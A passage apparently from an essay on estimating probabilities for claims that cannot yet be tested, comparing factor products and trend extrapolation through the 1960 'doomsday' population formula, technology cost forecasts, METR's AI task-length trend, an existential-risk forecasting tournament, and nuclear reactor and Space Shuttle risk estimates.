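mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when the two factors tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In the two-stage example, if the two chances are always either both 0.1 or both 0.9, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and the probability of the event rises from 25% to 41%. If one chance is 0.9 whenever the other is 0.1, the product is always 0.09, so the probability falls to 9%.

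With many sites, positive correlation between factors can raise both the expected count and the chance that the count is zero. If all nine factors in the toy galaxy share a single unknown value between 0 and 0.2, their high values coincide, and the expected number of civilisations rises from 100 to 5,120. Their low values also coincide, so the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 21% to 28%.

Sandberg and colleagues treat the Drake factors as uncorrelated. They acknowledge that, as Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown, strong enough correlations change what our failure to detect other civilisations implies about our own future. They tested two physical causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilise whole regions, and found only a modest effect. Neither test covers correlation between our uncertainties about different factors. Learning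 that chemistry organises itself far more readily than biologists now assume, for example, would probably raise our estimates of both fl and fi.

The AI survey shows how much such a correlation can matter. Respondents who were pessimistic about one stage tended to be pessimistic about others. The product of the six answers averages about 17% when each respondent's answers are kept together, but 9.65% when the draws mix answers from different respondents, which removes the correlation. If half of the respondents answered 90% at every stage and half answered 10%, the averages would be 27% with the answers kept together and 1.6% with them mixed, the same as for the strong or weak campaigner.

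Which average is better depends on why the answers are correlated. If respondents disagree about something that affects every stage, such as how quickly AI systems will gain abilities, then one of them may be right throughout, and each respondent's answers should be kept together. If some people give higher numbers than others whatever the question, mixing answers from different respondents does less harm. The survey cannot show which explanation is correct. The essay acknowledges that the method breaks down when the factors are correlated, but treats the correlations among the answers as too weak to change its conclusion.

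For a single event, an estimator can account for correlation without simulation by conditioning each stage's probability on success at the earlier stages. In the two-stage example with matching chances, the first stage gets 50% and the second, given success at the first, gets 82%, as for the campaigner. Their product, 41%, is exactly right. A simulation that gives every stage an independent distribution loses the correlation, even if each distribution is reasonable on its own. To keep it, the program has to draw the shared cause first in each round, then draw each factor from a distribution that depends on the value of that cause.

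## Extrapolating an observed trend

When people have measured a quantity related to a claim for many years, an estimator can extrapolate the trend instead of guessing at factors. Demographers and energy analysts do this routinely, usually a few years ahead and often accurately, but untestable claims tend to concern a much more distant future.

The forecaster first chooses a series of measurements that bears on the claim, and a type of curve that could plausibly have produced it. They fit the curve to the earlier part of the record and check it against later years that they held back. They then refit it to all the data and project future values, with a range that widens the further ahead they go. Finally, they argue from the series to the claim, since a population projection, for example, does not by itself show that there will be a famine. One famous forecast of world population failed even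 though its curve fit the data closely.

### A date for doomsday

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with the usual equation for a population of N individuals, in which the yearly increase is aN and a is the growth rate per head. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives the S-shaped *logistic* curve, which levels off at a ceiling and describes fruit flies in milk bottles well.

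Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate against nature more effectively, so a might rise with N. They tried

dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N

where a₀ and k are constants that the data must supply. Moving everything with N in it to one side and integrating gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. This is a *hyperbolic* curve. As t approaches t₀ the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity, so they called t₀ "doomsday".

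They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best values by least squares:

- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009
- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

The curve typically differed from an estimate by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, multiplying the formula's population for any year by the number of years left until late 2026 always gives roughly 180 or 190 billion. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, so the doubling time is 34 years in 1960 and five and a half years in 2016.

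The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November. According to a report in Science, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the centre of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, calls the date a joke and points to the margin of five and a half years either way.

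The day has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Formula divided by UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

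The formula predicted world population fairly well for thirty years, although the public health expert Harold Dorn had said in 1962 that it would set a record for how quickly events would show it to be unreliable. For much of that time the real population was even larger than the formula predicted. *Papers on World Population* lists a note that Umpleby wrote for Science in 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was then several hundred million above the formula's figure.

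The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The formula's total was in fact closest to the real population at about that time, when the two lines crossed, but its growth rate had been wrong for much longer. Between 1960 and 1975 the real population grew by about 2.0% a year and the formula's by 1.7%. Between 1975 and 1990 the real rate fell to 1.8% while the formula's rose to 2.2%. The totals matched well around 1990 because these two errors cancelled out. Anyone who had watched the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the trend break more than a decade earlier.

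### What the close fit could not show

The formula summarised two thousand years in which more people produced more food, which in turn supported more people. That link broke in the twentieth century, when people in one country after another became richer and had fewer children. A piece by Amanda Shendruk reposted on (Roughly) Daily (2026) notes that growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. According to Hart's *News just in* (2026), women had about five children on average in 1960, and there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people. Women now have about 2.2 children, and there are 16 births per 1,000 people. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found humanity is probably below the rate needed to replace itself. Nobody could have predicted this from the 24 estimates, because they all came from before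 the change showed in the world total.

Testing on held-back years would not have helped much either. Von Foerster and his colleagues came close to such a test when they asked how well earlier rulers could have dated doomsday with the evidence of their own time. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the date that von Foerster's team had fitted, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Because the comparison was with the team's own estimate, it showed only that the estimate had settled down. A proper test would have been to forecast the population of 1958 from the evidence available to Napoleon. If his t₀ had been up to 30 years out and the other constants correct, the forecast would have been between 30% too low and 76% too high, which is a fair result over a century and a half. Passing such a test would show that the curve held throughout the record, but not that it will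 go on holding.

The extrapolation was also longer than the authors thought. They considered it short because it went only 4% beyond the last observation in calendar time, but they were forecasting population. Their formula has the population doubling not quite five times between the year 1 and 1958, five more times by late 2024, and infinitely many times after that.

The margin of 5.5 years is misleading for a related reason. It covers the uncertainty in t₀ only if the hyperbolic curve is correct. Even with t₀ at the late end of the range, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. The date was also less certain than the margin implies. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with k at 1.17 and describes the result as a reasonably nice fit by eye.

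Facts from outside the series would have given an earlier warning. Demographers objected at the time that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, and the formula requires it to do so from the spring of 2025. The formula reaches a stricter limit by 2002, when it has the whole world growing at 4% a year, roughly the fastest rate any country has sustained through births alone. It also fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. The paper itself noted this failure and remarked that the assumption about communication must lose its meaning that far back.

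How much of this they believed is still disputed. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek and meant to show that people should limit population growth themselves before the planet did it for them. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) went through von Foerster's papers and found that he had trained as a magician and never broke character. When *Science* sent him a reply to the article, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering answer, which he had to revise hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke.

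The article does make a conditional claim, that population will approach infinity *if* it goes on growing as before. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed the conditions, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food. The article also proposed preventing doomsday by cutting the average family to just over two children, which is close to what happened. Two years later, a reply to critics discussed the difference between a projection and a forecast. A projection states what follows if conditions persist, so it can be correct even when they don't. But it gives no probability that they will persist, and the article went beyond projection by claiming that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years.

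### Three curves through the same points

Von Foerster and his colleagues had reasons for choosing a hyperbola over an exponential or logistic curve, but the data often cannot settle the choice. Suppose that someone measures a quantity for ten years, starting from 100, and fits these three curves:

- exponential: 100 × e^(0.1t)
- logistic, with a ceiling of 10,000: 10,000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.102t))
- hyperbolic, reaching infinity in year 100: 100 / (1 − t/100)^9.5

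| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 165 | 165 | 163 |
| 10 | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| 20 | 739 | 721 | 833 |
| 40 | 5,460 | 3,740 | 12,800 |
| 60 | 40,300 | 8,210 | 603,000 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 9,960 | infinite |

For the first ten years the curves stay within 2% of one another, too close for any realistic measurement to distinguish them. At year 20 the hyperbola is visibly higher, while the other two still differ by less than 3%. By year 60 the highest value is more than seventy times the lowest.

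The early data on a logistic curve give almost no information about the height of its ceiling. A ceiling of 100,000 would fit the first ten years just as well as 10,000. Growth in a finite world must stop somewhere, but without evidence for where, any ceiling a forecaster chooses is a guess.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) shows that many of the models behind climate policy included a "floor cost" below which the price of solar panels could never fall. Prices repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for floors and left them out of their own forecasts. Von Foerster had ignored a real limit, whereas the energy modellers imposed limits that did not exist, so a general preference for caution would not have prevented both errors.

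Knowing why a quantity changes helps more. Two rules are used to describe falling technology costs. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The two give the same curve while production grows exponentially, which can continue for decades in improving technologies. Their predictions differ when production growth slows, because under Wright's law the cost reductions then slow too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them on past data and found Wright's law only slightly better. When one rule's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels still needs to know which rule is right, since under Moore's law the subsidy would not make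 costs fall faster.

The choice of series matters as much as the choice of curve. Way and colleagues report that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have hardly changed. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are among the few technologies whose costs have fallen by around 10% a year for decades. Someone who picks a series because its trend is striking will tend to pick one of these few, and may expect the next technology to behave the same way.

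### How error grows with distance

Even with the right curve, a forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. Farmer and Lafond (2016) worked out how much less accurate for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* They modeled the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the trend, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the past m years.

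Consider a forecast τ years ahead. Its error has two independent parts. One is the sum of the shocks that will occur in those τ years, and since the variances of independent shocks add, this part has variance σ²τ. The other comes from the estimate of μ. An average of m yearly changes has variance σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the error in it by τ, so its contribution to the variance is σ²τ²/m. Together,

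variance of the forecast error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Most of the error in a short forecast comes from the shocks, but as the forecast gets longer the error in the trend becomes the larger source. The two contribute equally when τ = m, that is, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back.

For example, suppose a technology's cost has fallen 10% a year over 20 years of data and is 100 today. σ is 0.15, so a typical yearly shock is about 15%.

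| Years ahead | τ (shocks) | τ²/m (trend) | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 90 | 67 to 122 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 59 | 28 to 123 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 11 to 109 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 1.9 to 78 |
| 50 | 50 | 125 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 25 |

At 50 years the ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 2,000. A forecaster who allowed for the shocks but treated the trend as known would get a factor of only 64. (The true ranges should be a little wider still, because σ is also an estimate.)

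The rule has done well in tests. Way and colleagues describe a check on 50 technologies in which researchers made about 6,000 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at various past dates. The errors were close to the size that the theory predicts at every forecast distance. Way and colleagues then applied the version based on Wright's law to solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. They gave the method the true figures for later production, so this tested the link between production and cost but not the difficulty of forecasting production. Forecasters have also directly scored how such forecasts compare with expert judgement.

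Nobody has checked the rule on forecasts 50 or 100 years ahead, where many untestable claims lie. The rule also assumes the true trend never changes. In 1960, world population had a long record and small deviations, so a rule like this would have given a narrow range around the wrong curve. The estimator has to allow separately for the chance that the curve is wrong.

### From small asteroids to large ones

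Extrapolation can go beyond the data in size as well as in time. No one has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilisation, yet astronomers give a probability for one that few people dispute. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that rejects most estimates of this kind, accepts this one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises. They can extend that relation to larger impacts and estimate how much energy one would need to do global damage.

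The relation is roughly a power law, which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues fitted one to satellite records of flashes from objects exploding in the atmosphere. In their fit, the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT is

3.7 × E^(−0.9)

This line gives one impact of about 4 kilotons or more each year. It gives one of 10 megatons or more, about the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, about every thousand years. An asteroid a kilometre across would release something like 70,000 megatons, and the line gives an impact at least that large every 3 million years.

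The last figure probably understates the frequency. Estimates based on telescope counts of kilometre-sized asteroids are closer to one impact every half-million to a million years. The line fitted to small impacts is therefore off by a factor of several when extended across nearly seven orders of magnitude of energy. The error does little harm for this claim, because the telescope counts provide a second estimate that does not depend on the line, and craters on the Moon provide a third. Asteroids also follow the same orbital laws whatever their size, and people's worries about them do not change their orbits. Population forecasts have none of these advantages.

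The step from the series to the claim is also better supported for asteroids. An impact's energy determines the size of the blast and the amount of dust, and physicists can calculate both, though the effect on harvests and societies is harder to judge. The essay argues that AI has nothing equivalent, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it will need as much computation as a human brain, but according to the essay, those assumptions are far weaker than the ones behind the asteroid figures.

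### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their METR colleagues timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took between a few seconds and many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which this curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. It completed nearly all the tasks that take people under four minutes and fewer than one in ten of those that take more than four hours.

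The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and they doubled about every seven months. METR extended the line and concluded that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times 50 minutes. Reaching it takes between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

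People soon began to dispute how to fit the curve. Recent models were improving faster than the long-run trend, so the forecast depends heavily on where the fit begins. In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and refitted the trend, which gave a doubling time since 2023 of about 131 days, or 4.3 months. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks at the end of 2027 instead of in 2029.

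Others think the growth is faster than exponential. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) gave weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.3 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.3/(1 − 0.9), or 43 months, and the horizon is then infinite. Von Foerster's curve has the same form, except that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, since it would mean only that the length of a task no longer affects whether an AI system can do it. But the conclusion still follows from the choice of curve, and a few years of data cannot confirm that doubling times shrink by 10%. People who expect a slowdown can also point to a mechanism. Spending on training has grown enormously over the same years, and progress might slow if money or electricity ran short.

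New measurements have not settled which trend to extrapolate, partly because the newest ones, which forecasters need most, were the least certain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. Extending the seven-month line from 2025 gives just under three hours for a model released that month, and the 4.3-month line gives between five and six. The estimate appears to favor the faster curves, but METR's 95% range ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the set and few tasks were long enough to find its limit.

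The series also measures something narrower than its name suggests. The horizon at 50% success is much longer than the horizon at 80%, which was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR scored most of the tasks automatically. In 2025 its researchers examined 18 tasks from real software projects and found that the same model's code passed the tests 38% of the time but was never ready to use without further work. Later models are far better, but the horizon on automatically scored tasks may still exceed the horizon on ordinary work by an amount that changes from year to year.

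Even if the curve is right and AI systems can do month-long software projects by 2030, that does not give a probability of harm. With asteroids, physics lets us calculate the damage from the energy of an impact. No known law relates the length of the tasks an AI system can do to the chance that people misuse it or lose control of it, and no one knows whether there is a threshold. Two forecasters could both put 90% on month-long tasks by 2030. If one then gives a 20% chance of catastrophe in such a world and the other gives 0.1%, multiplying gives 18% and 0.09%. They disagree only about the second number, which neither of them got from the trend.

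METR's series can therefore supply one factor in a factor product. Of Carlsmith's six premises about AI, it bears mainly on the first, that people will be able to build such systems. The other five remain matters of judgement.

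## How the two methods have done when the answer arrived

We may never find out whether estimates about alien civilisations are right, but people have used the same methods on questions that now have answers, such as what solar panels would cost in 2019. The best-documented cases come from energy costs, a forecasting tournament, nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle.

### Energy costs in 2019

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert elicitation with trend extrapolation for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. For the trend forecasts, Meng and colleagues projected costs from various past dates to 2019 with four models, some based on Moore's law and others on Wright's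 law. Every forecast was a probability distribution, and none reached more than ten years ahead.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The experts' ranges were too narrow, and the models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts did worse even though experts can know of developments that have not yet reached the published data. Meng and colleagues also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, and there too the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

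Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because climate policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. Six technologies are weak evidence of a general bias, though. If each median had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would have been too high 11% of the time by luck. The true chance is higher because the same policies affected all six. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team also warns against concluding that models beat experts in general, since it could compare only technologies with both expert forecasts and a price record.

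Experts on wind power later corrected their forecasts in the same direction. Those surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what experts had predicted in 2015.

Results from a much larger set of technologies also support extrapolating costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas by forecasting the later costs of 62 technologies from their earlier costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law again close behind.

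A new technology has no price record to extrapolate, so analysts often have to rely on experts. Experts may do better if they are asked about the technology's components instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex each component's design was and how much it had to be customised. They then projected costs using the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%. The histories of all three were already known, so this is a weaker test than a real forecast. But the result agrees with the experiments on splitting questions, where splitting helped only if people could judge the parts better than the whole.

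### Thirty-eight questions about the near future

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Participants answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. They could earn money for accuracy and persuasion.

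By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out the biggest surprises. In the first four rows of the table, the percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the result that occurred. The last two rows give median forecasts.

| Question | Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
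| Best AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Higher than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Higher than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | Higher than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
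| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in every row. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

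The four AI rows probably all reflect one fact, that AI improved faster than most people expected. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by between two and four to one. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that calculation treats the rows as independent.

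Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicts that a rare disaster will not happen this year is right every year until it does. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

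Forecasters did better in a later survey about AI in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Many who explained their Cybench forecasts had said the tasks were hard and had not extended the trend in past scores.

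### What the scores say about 2100

The tournament also asked about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Experts and superforecasters differed most over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

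The participants who did well on the 38 questions did not agree about 2100. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. The AI experts' better forecasts of test scores are therefore not much of a reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

One reason is that the pace of AI progress is only one factor in the risk. When a follow-up question required superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence or something comparable would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' figure, which did not assume this. Faster progress could therefore persuade superforecasters that such AI is more likely to arrive without changing their minds about what would happen next.

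Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result that could prove them wrong will arrive soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Early results are therefore unlikely to settle the argument, because people who agree about the next three years will get similar scores however much they disagree about 2100.

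The medians also depend on who took part and how the organisers asked. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this on them.

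### Core melts

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. Engineers listed events that could start an accident and multiplied the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems would then fail. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the backup fails one time in ten, this sequence melts a core once in a million reactor-years. The engineers added up these factor products for every route to a core melt that they could think of and estimated one melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

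*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this calculated rate with what happened. Reactors around the world had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, so anyone who had checked then would have found ten times the calculated rate. The count is debatable. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, partly because three reactors were damaged at Fukushima.

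If there were one melt every 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 melts in 15,000 reactor-years, and three or more would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the worldwide risk was higher than calculated. It is weaker evidence against the study, which was about American reactors. Only Three Mile Island was American, and the United States had accumulated about 4,000 reactor-years by 2014. Even if the study was right, there was an 18% chance of at least one melt in that time.

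The causes of the accidents are more informative than the count. At Three Mile Island, the operators had poor instruments for diagnosing the problem, and the study's engineers had not included this in their estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators' actions contributed to the disaster, and risk analysts of the time did not model that kind of error. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk, which gives one melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's figure. But this comparison is too generous to the study, since any list of dangers will look accurate if the accidents missing from it are not counted. The engineers may have estimated the factors about right, but they missed some of the ways an accident could happen.

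### The Space Shuttle

NASA's estimates for the Shuttle were much further off. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

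The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

This comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman collected their figures after Challenger had exploded. Over the 110 flights after that, the chance of at least one more loss was 67% by the engineers' figure and 0.1% by the managers'.

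In the *Los Angeles Times* article "Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride", a NASA official recalls other estimates of the risk, including 1 in 10,000 from before Challenger and a contractor's 1 in 78 from just after it. Benjamin and colleagues include an estimate of 1 in 35 by an analyst named Weatherwax.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
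| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA before Challenger, as an official recalled it | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Contractor, just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Past solid-fuel rockets, two per Shuttle | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The managers' figure did not come from careful use of either method. NASA explained in writing that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

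Simple counting would have given a far better estimate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, which makes about 1 in 25 per Shuttle flight because each Shuttle used two. Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a risk of 1 in 26 on the next flight, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 50. Twenty-four flights were too few to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

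NASA officials did extrapolate from past flights when they judged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, whose failure destroyed Challenger. Hot gas had eroded the seals on some earlier flights, by up to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight. Officials predicted the erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, some of it twice the predicted value. As with von Foerster's population curve, the fit to past data could not show that the same conditions would continue.

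The Shuttle's flight record cannot settle every disagreement that Feynman found. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of an accident caused by the main engines at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, NASA management at 1 in 100,000 and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. In 135 flights, no Shuttle was lost because of a main engine. That outcome was 7% likely if the risk per flight was 2 in 100, 64% likely if it was 1 in 300, and almost certain at the two lowest estimates. Two accidents were enough to refute a very low estimate of the total risk, but the absence of an engine disaster is almost no evidence about which of the lower engine estimates was right.

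### NASA's estimate in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years to work out the risk on earlier flights. Orr (2015) summarises the figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, in 2011. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after NASA fixed the causes of each accident. The total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

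If the risk of loss had been between 1 in 10 and 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had only about a 10% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. NASA was either quite lucky or in less danger than the hindsight estimate implies. Hamlin's model includes what engineers learned from both accidents, so the accidents are not an independent test of it.

The model is still useful for estimating how much a careful calculation would have missed. Benjamin and colleagues took the risks revealed by the two accidents and lowered them to the levels engineers would have assumed if the accidents had not happened. By this reckoning, the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed factor product would have given at the time. That product would still have been much closer than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

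They found similar ratios for other rockets by comparing early and later failure rates. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. For the Delta it was about equal to the known risk, because Delta's designers had replaced parts that proved unreliable in an earlier rocket, the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches.

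Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines for how much to add to a calculated risk. For a new system that uses familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety as the priority, they suggest adding an amount about equal to the calculated risk. For a system like the Shuttle they suggest adding four times the calculated risk, and for a rushed system with very new technology up to nine times. A calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 500, 1 in 200 or as much as 1 in 100. They add nothing for a system that has completed at least 125 flights or other operating cycles and whose failure rate has levelled off.

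These multipliers come mostly from space programmes and depend partly on judgements about which risks engineers should have known. People also re-examine risk calculations more often after an accident than after decades of safe operation, so the famous cases probably make factor products look worse than they are on average.

### Choosing a method

The scored cases suggest choosing a method according to what people have already measured.

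| What exists | Where to start | How it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A long series of the quantity itself | Trend extrapolation, compared with a no-change forecast | The trend breaks, or the range covers only errors within the chosen curve |
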